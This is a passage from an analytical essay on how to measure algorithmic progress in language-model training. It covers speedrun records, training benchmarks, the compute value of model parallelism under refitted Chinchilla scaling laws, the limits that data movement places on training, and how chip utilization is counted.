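The six changes in the upper group multiply to about 3.0× and the three in the lower group to 1.33×. The division is approximate. The second record, for example, also padded the embedding table to a size that GPUs process faster. Other records are too mixed to sort. One 1.43× speedup came from replacing ordinary attention over 1,024 tokens with FlexAttention over 64,000, which changed both the work the model does and the code that performs it.

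Sharding accounts for some of the speedup. Muon's updates take more arithmetic than Adam's, and at first every GPU computed all of them. Dividing this work, so that each GPU updated some matrices and sent the results to the others, cut training time by 14%. ZeRO's first stage divides the optimizer similarly, but mainly to save memory.

Token savings account for an even larger share of the total speedup than of the speedup in the sample. By early 2025, training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes, a factor of 15.3, and the number of training tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. The time per token therefore improved by only about 1.1×. The three changes in the lower group alone should have improved it by more, but some of the changes that saved tokens also made each step slower.

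A record attempt from May 2026 shows this tradeoff. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes adding 36 learned numbers that control how much of each token's own information the attention layers remove from their output. The rest of the model already has that information. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version on eight H200 GPUs.

| Version | Scheduled steps | Seconds | Loss |
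|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record's code | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.2794 |
| Same code, fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.2832 (fails) |
| New attention, fewer steps | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.2787 |

Dropping 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra attention work added 1.09 seconds, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds. Counting only steps would include the full saving but leave out the added time.

djdumpling and two classmates also tried starting training with shorter texts, which made the steps faster. But the software had to recompile the program whenever the text length changed, and this took more time than the faster steps saved.

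Over the whole contest up to 2026, Gundlach estimates that improvements other than FLOP savings contributed only about 1.1×. He used AI models to estimate each record's FLOP, so the number is approximate, but it agrees with the calculation from token counts. He also points out that the 2024 starting point already had FlashAttention and other fast code. Much of the engineering was therefore done before the contest began.

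The 31× speedup is also a poor measure of how fast researchers discover new methods. METR sorted the records by origin and attributed 6.7× to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to adaptations of existing ideas, and 1.6× to new inventions. Much of the early progress was catching up with what other researchers already knew. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within the next three months.

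Some gains carry over to larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233. Doing so with Karpathy's code cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same version was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point, although the two comparisons use different targets.

### Benchmarks that exclude one kind of progress

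Two benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, use rules to separate better training algorithms from better engineering.

AlgoPerf fixes the models, the data and the hardware, and measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a target on each of several tasks, such as translation and speech recognition. Entrants can change the optimizer and its settings, but they can't win by writing faster versions of the basic operations in PyTorch or JAX, the benchmark's two supported software libraries. In the first competition, in 2024, the best entry with tuned settings used an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo and trained about 28% faster than the baseline.

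Even this rule can't fully exclude engineering. Shampoo does more arithmetic per update than Adam, and the distributed version divides that work among the chips. If each chip had to do all of it, Shampoo would save the same number of steps but less time.

The nanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track counts training steps instead of seconds. Faster code therefore doesn't improve a result, but an optimizer that saves 2% of the steps would count as an improvement even if it doubled the time per step. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 after about 10,000 runs in total.

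MLPerf Training measures the opposite kind of progress. In its closed division, entrants must train a specified model to a specified quality, with little freedom to change the mathematics. They can choose the hardware, the number format and how they divide the model among chips. In 2024, Nvidia reported that 512 H100s completed the GPT-3 task 27% faster than the same number of H100s had a year earlier. Since the model and chips were the same, the gain came from software.

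MLPerf training times can reflect improvements in model parallelism. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 2.8 terabytes, which is the memory of at least 35 H100s, so every entrant has to split the model across chips. A better pipeline schedule, or a better match between tensor parallelism and the network, then shortens the training run.

### A definition in compute and an example in time

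Researchers sometimes switch between these two kinds of measurement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study whether AI systems that contribute to AI research could accelerate progress without further growth in other inputs. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capabilities. But their example uses training time. They say algorithmic progress reduced the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and they set the growth in algorithmic efficiency equal to 700.

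That figure probably comes from Whitfill, one of the paper's authors. METR cites his estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and notes that it includes throughput gains, such as those from BF16 and FlashAttention. METR puts his estimate of FLOP efficiency gains at roughly 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years. If the two estimates cover the same period, the remaining 17× to 26× comes from performing the arithmetic faster, which the definition excludes.

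Even with the hardware held fixed, this remainder depends partly on chip design. An H100's peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 67 teraFLOP/s, compared with 989 in BF16. Moving old 32-bit code to BF16 could speed up the arithmetic by up to 15×, but only because Nvidia built special units for 16-bit numbers. Google's TPU v3 also multiplied matrices in BF16, so OpenAI's original run may already have had much of this benefit. That could explain why utilization in the comparison with nanochat rose by only about 4.5×, or 2.3× with the higher estimate of GPT-2's compute.

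The choice of measure would matter in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which calculates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A 700-fold gain over seven years is about 2.55× a year. In logarithmic terms, this is almost twice as fast as 1.65× a year, so the estimated return would also almost double. However, the main estimates they list for efficiency growth use training compute, so the mismatch may be confined to the example. They also acknowledge that a fuller measure would have to include performance on practical tasks and how gains change with scale.

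### GPT-2 fits on one chip

Systems advances count when progress is measured in dollars or hours, but methods for training models too large for one chip still contribute almost nothing when the target is GPT-2 performance. GPT-2's weights, gradients and optimizer state take 24 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB. The speedrun's model needs only about 2 GB. Each of the eight GPUs can therefore hold a complete copy, and ordinary data parallelism is enough to use them all.

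GPT-2 was harder to fit in memory when OpenAI trained it. It was slightly too large to train with plain data parallelism on the 32 GB chips that Rajbhandari and colleagues used. Chips with more memory have since removed this limit. A comparison between 2019 and 2026 includes this in the change in hardware, even though engineers had already found software methods to work around the limit.

Memory still has a small effect on nanochat. Its larger model runs out of memory if each GPU processes 32 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, so the program runs the forward and backward passes on 16 texts, then on another 16, and then updates the weights. Sharding or recomputation could free enough memory to process all 32 together, but this would at most remove the inefficiency of splitting them into two groups.

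Gundlach makes a related point when he asks why companies invest so much in better parallelism if it explains so little of the speedrun's progress. He answers that much of this work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because it allows laboratories to train much larger models. MLPerf's GPT-3 task includes such a model, but it can only compare successful ways of splitting the model across chips. An unsplit baseline is impossible because an H100 holding the whole model would run out of memory before completing a single step.

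## What a limit on model size would cost in compute

The value of splitting a model can be measured as the extra compute, in FLOP, that a smaller, unsplit model would need to reach the same loss.

Suppose nobody had found a way to divide a dense model among chips, so every chip had to hold the whole model. With 80 GB of memory per chip and 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model would have 5 billion parameters, even if activations took no space. A laboratory could still use data parallelism across as many chips as it wanted to buy.

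### The constants

The price depends heavily on the constants in the scaling law, and those that Hoffmann and colleagues published fit their own data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the law again. They traced the poor fit to two causes. The published data exponent was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the program that did the fitting had stopped too early. Their version is

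L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the compute-optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, although their published constants imply a ratio of about 70.

### Matching a run of 10²³ FLOP

The irreducible loss of 1.8172 is the same for every model, so only the other two terms matter. The calculation below is for a budget of 10²³ FLOP.

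1. Minimizing the loss while holding 6ND at C gives N = 0.1196 × (C/6)^0.5126. The best unrestricted model therefore has 29.4 billion parameters and trains on 566 billion tokens.
2. Its size term, 482.01/N^0.3478, is 0.1101 and its data term, 2085.43/D^0.3658, is 0.1047. They add up to 0.2149.
3. A model with 5 billion parameters has a size term of 0.2041, however much text it reads. To match the larger model, it has to bring its data term down to 0.0108.
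4. That takes about 282 trillion tokens, roughly 500 times as many as the larger model needs.
5. The training compute is 6 × 5 billion × 282 trillion, or 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 85 times the original budget.

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

| Compute of the best unrestricted run (FLOP) | Its parameters | Its tokens | Tokens a 5-billion-parameter model needs | Compute multiple |
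|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.39 trillion | 1.2 |
| 2 × 10²² | 12.9 billion | 258 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10²² | 20.6 billion | 404 billion | 8.4 trillion | 5.0 |
| 10²³ | 29.4 billion | 566 billion | 282 trillion | 85 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32.3 billion | 619 billion | 4,500 trillion | 1,100 |
| Above about 1.3 × 10²³ | Over 34 billion | Over 650 billion | No amount is enough | None |

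Below about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the limit has no effect because the best model has fewer than 5 billion parameters. At 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the unrestricted model's size and data terms add up to 0.204, which equals the size term alone for a 5-billion-parameter model. Above that, the smaller model could not match the unrestricted model's loss, however much text it trained on.

### Extra compute and saved compute

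The multiple of 85 measures how much more compute a restricted laboratory would need to match an unrestricted one. A laboratory with a fixed budget may care more about how little compute an unrestricted rival would need to match it. Ho warns against conflating these two quantities.

| Budget (FLOP) | Extra compute the restricted laboratory needs to match its rival | Compute the rival could save and still match the restricted laboratory |
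|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²³ | 85× | 2.8× |
| 10²⁴ | No amount is enough | 14× |
| 10²⁵ | No amount is enough | 98× |

With 10²³ FLOP, the restricted laboratory gets a model as good as an unrestricted one trained with 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. So at this budget, splitting the model reduces the compute needed by a factor of 85 if the unrestricted laboratory's compute is held fixed, or 2.8 if the restricted laboratory's is. The second factor is always finite, but at large budgets it grows almost in proportion to the budget, because the restricted laboratory's extra compute barely improves its model.

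Gundlach and colleagues allow for this by defining the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C. A single multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen budget. They also note that if a method's performance levels off, the function may be undefined at some performance targets, because the method would need "infinite" compute to reach them. The performance of a 5-billion-parameter model levels off in this way.

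### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, but it has no such breaking point. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove scales as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treat as a typical budget for 2023, the extrapolated factor is 352, even for transformers with a poor balance of parameters and tokens. With enough compute, an LSTM could still reach any of these targets.

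Correcting that poor balance is a closer parallel to the size limit. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The old rule makes large models too big for their training text, the opposite of what a memory limit does. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction saves a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and that at very large budgets the saving grows roughly as the square root of compute.

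At that 2023 budget, the 80 GB limit would multiply the compute needed by only 1.3. With the 32 GB chips that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, the limit would be 2 billion parameters and the factor about 18. The value of splitting a model therefore depends on the chip's memory as well as the budget, while the transformer's advantage in FLOP does not depend on memory.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the reference chosen. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The transformers' efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve relative to dense transformers, because sparsity gives a constant twofold gain over them. The reference matters in the same way for model splitting. A growing laboratory can use the same software for years and still appear to make faster and faster algorithmic progress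 relative to a laboratory that cannot split its models. It makes no algorithmic progress relative to one that already splits them.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because they are extrapolated from very small models. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves Gundlach and colleagues' total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

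### Algorithms that wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take scale dependence to an extreme. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A is 5, capability is 50. Doubling A to 10 doubles capability to 100, but doubling A again to 20 has no effect until compute increases. If T also rises to 20, capability rises to 400. Better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, so an automated research program with fixed compute would eventually stop making progress.

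This formula is an illustration, not an estimate, and it does not mention parallelism. But T has to mean the compute that a laboratory can use to train one model. A laboratory restricted to 5 billion parameters could buy chips for 10²⁵ FLOP and gain little more than it would from 10²³. Algorithms that help only in larger runs would then look worthless, although the laboratory would need a way to divide the model among its chips rather than a better algorithm or more chips.

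Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because growing compute made them worth finding. Under a lasting constraint, researchers might have found methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This explanation, which economists call directed technical change, weakens the case for a hard limit.

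If nobody could split a model, researchers would have had strong reasons to get more out of 5 billion parameters, for example by passing text through the same layers several times. The scaling law describes the models people trained, so it doesn't account for methods they would have developed only under a size limit. So 85 is an estimate of the extra compute needed if nothing else changed, and it is probably too high if researchers had adapted to the limit.

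### How firm the limit is

Existing methods could already loosen the limit on model size, though they would slow training. If offloading left only the 16-bit weights on the chip, 80 GB would hold 40 billion parameters, and the point beyond which no amount of compute can make up for the limit would rise from 1.3 × 10²³ to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But offloading is itself a systems advance, so a calculation that allows it measures only the value of the remaining methods.

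Under the refitted law, the breaking point rises as the 1.95 power of the largest model that fits in memory, so doubling the memory would almost quadruple the breaking point. A chip with 320 GB could hold 20 billion parameters, which would raise it to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On an 80 GB chip, storing the weights, gradients and optimizer state in 12 bytes per parameter, as DeepSeek did, would raise it to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The limit would constrain sparse models more than dense ones. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of stored to active parameters, a model with 5 billion parameters would use only about 280 million per token.

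The constants are a bigger source of doubt. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, even unrounded, the compute multiple at 10²³ FLOP is only 2.4 instead of 85, and the breaking point is 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues make a strong case that their constants fit the data better, but they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. The multiple of 85 depends on a remaining difference of 0.0108, so a small error in the size term would change it a lot. The table's lower rows are therefore a better guide to the curve's shape than to its exact height.

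They also lie far outside the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens. The small model's 0.39 trillion tokens in the first row fall within that range, but 282 trillion is over 500 times the maximum. It is also more than eight times the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4, and a laboratory might not find 282 trillion tokens of useful text.

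Tests give mixed support for extrapolating the formula that far. *Skaling* (2026) fitted it to a large set of training runs called Farseer and found that its prediction error was 2.6 times as large for runs with more tokens than those in the fit, and 3.2 times as large far outside the fitted range. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs, the error did not grow when the test runs had more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to grow parameters and tokens together holds under various changes to the analysis. This supports the estimates for the unrestricted runs, which use about 20 tokens per parameter, but is little evidence about a model trained on 56,000 tokens per parameter.

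Regardless of these details, some breaking point exists under any law in which a model of fixed size stops improving at a loss that larger models can beat. The evidence that the limit multiplies the required compute by about 1 at small budgets, and by rapidly more at larger ones, is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular multiplier in between.

### How long the run would take

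The comparison has so far ignored time, but at a budget of 10²³ FLOP, memory is a much tighter limit than time. One H100 running at 40% of its peak BF16 speed of 989 teraFLOP/s would take eight years to perform that many operations. That is too long for most purposes, but 33 H100s could do it in 90 days, and data parallelism can easily use that many chips.

The small model that is supposed to match this run would be harder to train. Doing its 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take about 2,750 H100s. If each batch has 4 million tokens, the 282 trillion tokens make 70 million batches, which leaves about 0.11 seconds for each. But after every batch, each chip has to send about 20 GB to average the gradients. At 50 GB per second, the speed of the connections between DeepSeek's servers, that takes 0.4 seconds, so the exchanges alone would take almost eleven months.

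Larger batches would reduce the number of exchanges, but they eventually waste text. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all text, and more tokens make it more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough, further accuracy hardly improves the update. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use a formula from earlier work for the fall in loss from one update:

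ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise measures how noisy the gradients are. The batch size is critical when b equals b_noise. If b_noise stayed constant during training, a run at the critical batch size would need twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch ten times as large would reduce the updates to 1.1 times the minimum but raise the tokens to 11 times the minimum. Increasing the batch beyond the critical size therefore uses much more compute for a small reduction in training time.

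With data parallelism, each chip needs at least one text, so the number of texts in a batch limits the number of chips even if every chip has unlimited memory. A batch of 4 million tokens has about 1,950 texts of 2,048 tokens, enough for 1,950 H100s. Those chips perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. A laboratory could also divide each text among several chips, but the chips would then have to exchange data in the attention layers. Tensor parallelism avoids this limit, so it helps finish a large run on time as well as fit the model into memory.

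The critical batch size grows as models improve, but probably slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that it should rise in inverse proportion to the part of the loss that training can still remove. It would then grow as roughly the 1/6 power of training compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute could use a batch about three times as large. Another study they cite found an exponent of 0.33, which would make the batch ten times as large, but many of its models were small for the amount of text they trained on.

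### The limit with every method combined

Model parallelism raises the limit that time places on the size of a training run, but does not remove it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could be with the best combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. They modelled a transformer as a stack of 100 blocks with two matrix multiplications each, and usually assumed a batch of 4 million tokens. With 2024 technology, they found that utilization starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP and that three-month runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible.

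Utilization falls as each chip's share of a calculation shrinks, because the chip spends more of its time moving data. Halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 can perform about 299 multiply-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. By the paper's formula, it needs square matrices at least 896 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. Connections between servers usually limit utilization before main memory does.

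Combining methods delays the problem because each divides the work along a different dimension. If network traffic were the only concern, a laboratory with 16 times as many chips would use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times as much tensor parallelism. Relying on a single method would create more traffic.

The limit near 10³¹ FLOP comes from latency, the minimum time an operation takes, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate it at about 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the communication that follows. Each update requires four multiplications in sequence for each of the 100 blocks, two forward and two backward, so it takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allow about 2.2 billion updates, or 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has 430 trillion parameters, and training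 it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More chips would not help, because each update can start only after the previous one finishes.

These estimates are accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude at best, because the compute at which utilization starts to fall depends on the square of the batch size and the fourth power of the smallest efficient matrix width. The calculation also leaves out some communication and assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, so real runs would probably hit the limits earlier. For comparison, DeepSeek-V4's training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which the calculation predicts that utilization starts to fall.

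Faster connections between servers could raise that level to about 10³⁰ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better hardware to raise it by no more than two orders of magnitude. Further growth would require larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, so that less of the work has to happen in sequence. These changes would come from research on optimizers and architectures. An optimizer that worked with batches ten times as large, without increasing how much the model learns from each token, would make much larger runs possible but would show a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in any small test.

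## How the cases compare, and which account records each

A run's training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula to developers who need to find out whether the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act apply to their model. Effective compute has one more factor:

effective compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

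Algorithmic efficiency here is the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method.

If utilization rises, a laboratory can train the same model with fewer chips or in less time. Training compute grows only if the laboratory uses the gain to perform more FLOP.

### Where each technique enters

Model parallelism and sharding let a lab use more chips to train one large model. Better schedules raise utilization, and low precision raises the chips' peak speed. The table compares each technique with training the same model without it, assuming chips with enough memory where necessary. Utilization excludes recomputed work, and N in 6ND counts active parameters. The last column shows which account FLOP-based studies would credit.

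| Technique | FLOP performed | Memory per chip | Utilization | Loss at the same 6ND | Account credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline parallelism | Same | Lower | Lower, from idle time | Same | Compute growth |
| Zero-bubble schedules, DualPipe | Same | Same or higher than 1F1B | Higher than 1F1B | Same | Compute growth |
| Asynchronous pipelines | Same | Higher than in a synchronous pipeline | Higher than in a synchronous pipeline | Often higher | Compute growth, with a loss in algorithms |
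| Tensor parallelism | Slightly more | Lower | Lower, above all across servers | Same | Compute growth |
| ZeRO and FSDP | Same | Lower | Lower on slow links | Same | Compute growth |
| Offloading to CPU or disk | Same | Lower | Lower on slow links | Same | Compute growth |
| Full recomputation | A third more | Much lower | About a quarter lower | Same | Compute growth |
| Selective recomputation | About 1% to 3% more | Lower | Slightly lower | Same | Compute growth |
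| 16-bit training | Same | Lower for activations only | Depends on the peak used | Same | Hardware |
| 8-bit and 4-bit training | Same | Little change | Lower against the faster peak | Same or slightly higher | Hardware, with a small loss in algorithms |
| Mixture-of-experts | Fewer for the same loss | Higher | Lower unless communication is hidden | Lower | Algorithms |
| Expert parallelism | Same | Lower | Lower unless communication is hidden | Same | Compute growth |

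Many of the techniques counted as compute growth lower utilization. The formula can't show their main benefit, because it gives the total amount of arithmetic but not how a laboratory divides it between parameters and tokens.

Parallelism could still count as algorithmic progress if we directly compared laboratories that can split large models with laboratories that can't, at equal compute. But in Ho and colleagues' fit, the difference would count as compute.

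Some models of AI progress leave out utilization. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), puts the dollar cost of a unit of effective compute at 1/(H × S), where H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP per year for each dollar, and S is software efficiency, in effective FLOP per actual FLOP. It bases today's cost on a $30,000 H100 that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is close to the chip's peak speed and gives roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. At 40% utilization, a dollar buys only 0.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, and neither H nor S, as defined, includes the difference.

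*GATE* lists software development and specialized staff among the extra costs of large clusters, so it counts some systems engineering as an expense. It also assumes that better software improves all existing compute, while better hardware improves only new purchases. A better pipeline schedule is like software in this respect, because it speeds up chips that a laboratory already owns. But the schedule leaves S unchanged, because each FLOP is as useful as before.

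### When restored utilization counts twice

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year, including ways of "running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. In his example, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips, and utilization falls to 40% because the larger cluster has new communication problems. When its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, the company records a 1.5× algorithmic gain.

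Byrnes doesn't say how many chips the company buys. Suppose it goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000 and the run takes just as long.

| | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent number of chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| After the engineering work | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

The final run performs twice as many FLOP as the first, and each FLOP is equally useful for training, so effective compute has doubled. Whether the 1.5× belongs in the account depends on how the company measures growth in compute.

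| Compute measured by | Compute growth | Software gain recorded | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed, first run to last | 2 | None | 2 |
| FLOP performed, first run to last | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chips owned | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chips owned | 2 | 0.67 × 1.5 = 1 | 2 |
| FLOP performed, up to the engineering work | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |

The second row is Byrnes's double count. The 1,200 already includes the engineers' work, so multiplying by 1.5 counts that work twice. The third row gives the same wrong answer for a different reason. A chip count leaves out utilization, so the company may account for utilization separately, but then it has to include both the fall from 60% to 40% and the recovery.

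The engineers did achieve a 1.5× gain in productivity in the last row, which compares the same 2,000 chips before and after. It is a mistake to multiply that gain by a measure of compute that already includes it, or to record recoveries but not losses. If utilization fell and recovered this way every year, a company that recorded only the recoveries would report a 17-fold gain after seven years, even though utilization was back where it started.

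Amodei may not have made this mistake, because his examples are in dollars. A 2× multiplier gives the same coding score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and restoring utilization on an existing cluster does cut the cost of a run by a third. A multiplier in dollars would be consistent if he multiplied it by growth in spending instead of growth in FLOP and also recorded the losses. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model and is guessing at what Amodei includes.

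In his second example, a company buys chips that support a lower-precision number format, and its engineers adapt the training method to make the format work, which cuts the price by a factor of 1.3. Suppose the old chip has a 16-bit peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and runs at 40% of that, or 400. The new chip costs the same and has an 8-bit peak of 2,000, and the adapted software achieves 520. The hardware improved by a factor of 2 and utilization fell from 40% to 26%, so the combined improvement is a factor of 1.3. Multiplying the full hardware improvement by a 1.3× algorithmic gain would give 2.6, twice the real improvement.

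Byrnes would credit this gain to hardware, since an outsider would see only that the company had bought chips with more FLOP per dollar. That avoids the double count but gives the engineers no credit for a gain the chip could not have produced with the old software.

### Has systems work only held utilization steady?

Byrnes claims more broadly that companies need a great deal of engineering just to keep utilization constant as chips get faster and clusters get larger. If a company's utilization is about the same as last year but its models are bigger, an outside observer would record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress.

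The table lists published or calculated figures for some well-known runs. Epoch AI says GPT-3's training run lasted two weeks. If OpenAI used 10,000 V100s with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s each and trained on 300 billion tokens, utilization was about 21%. These inputs are all round numbers, so the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

| Run | Chips | Number format | Utilization |
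|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 10,000 V100s | 16-bit | About 21% |
| Nvidia's trillion-parameter speed test (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 16-bit | About 39% |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 16-bit | 46% |
| Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter speed test (2022) | 2,240 A100s | 16-bit | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | Mostly 8-bit | 35% of 16-bit peak, 17% of 8-bit peak |
| nanochat (January 2026) | 8 H100s | 16-bit | 50% |

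The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds a low figure for 2026, 21% on B300s.

Utilization seems to have roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022. It has shown no sign of a further rise since then, and the 8-bit and B300 figures could be read as a fall. So Byrnes's description of utilization as holding steady fits the years after 2022 better than the two years before.

Differences in definition are large enough to hide a moderate trend in either direction:

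- **Which work counts.** DeepSeek-V3's 35% becomes 39% or 44% depending on how much attention arithmetic the calculation includes. Nvidia's 2021 test ran at 52% of peak if recomputed activations count.
- **Which peak applies.** Measuring an 8-bit run against the 16-bit peak doubles its utilization.
- **Which hours count.** Beam's 21% is for steady operation and falls to 18% with slow restarts included. Nvidia's two speed tests lasted only long enough to time the training steps, so they include no failures at all.
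- **How hard the run was.** Nanochat's eight GPUs sit in one server and each holds the whole model, so its 50% is a much easier achievement than PaLM's 46%.

Steady utilization also doesn't show how much work it took to keep it steady. That depends on how far utilization would have fallen with the old software. The hardware gives some idea, since peak 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew about eightfold from the V100 to the H100.

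| | V100 | H100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 125 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s | 7.9× |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5× |
| Links within a server | 300 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 3× |

Suppose a program on V100s spends 75% of each step on arithmetic and 25% on transfers within the server, with no overlap. On H100s, the arithmetic takes 9.5% of the old step time and the transfers take 8.3%, so arithmetic fills only 53% of the new step. Engineers would need to make the whole step 1.4 times faster to get back to 75%. If they also switched to 8-bit arithmetic but kept sending 16-bit numbers, arithmetic's share would be 36%.

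Bandwidth between servers has kept up better with arithmetic speed. It grew from about 6 GB per second for each GPU in Nvidia's 2019 servers to 50 in DeepSeek's, an eightfold increase that roughly matches the growth in arithmetic speed. Companies that paid for faster networks therefore deserve some of the credit for steady utilization.

The ZeRO tests are more direct evidence. Models of similar size ran at under 5% of peak with tensor parallelism across two servers, and at over 30% with ZeRO added. The baseline was poor, but the gap suggests, as Byrnes's account implies, that utilization would have fallen sharply if laboratories had scaled up their models without changing their software.

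Utilization also has a ceiling of 100%, so a run at 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5. Going from GPT-3's 21% to 100% would give less than 5×, while gains of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes guesses that on a fixed setup, optimization could be worth perhaps 20× over a hasty first version, and still 3× many months later. He doesn't think such gains can keep compounding at 10× every two years.

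### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI has estimated how much each factor contributed to the growth in training compute of leading models since 2018. It used models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and fitted a separate trend to each factor. Epoch AI gives these yearly growth rates:

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 |
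| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Product of the three | 4.27× | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The first three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than 4.27×, because the data for each factor come from partly different models. The 4.27× figure uses only models for which all three factors are known. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third, and chip speed for a little over a quarter.

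Epoch AI left utilization out of its main result because the data were poor and the effect small. It had figures for only 22 models, among which utilization rose by 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence for a rise. Including utilization would have attributed about 7% of the growth to it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a 2024 cost study that draws on Epoch AI's database, recorded utilization along with each model's training time and the type and number of its chips.

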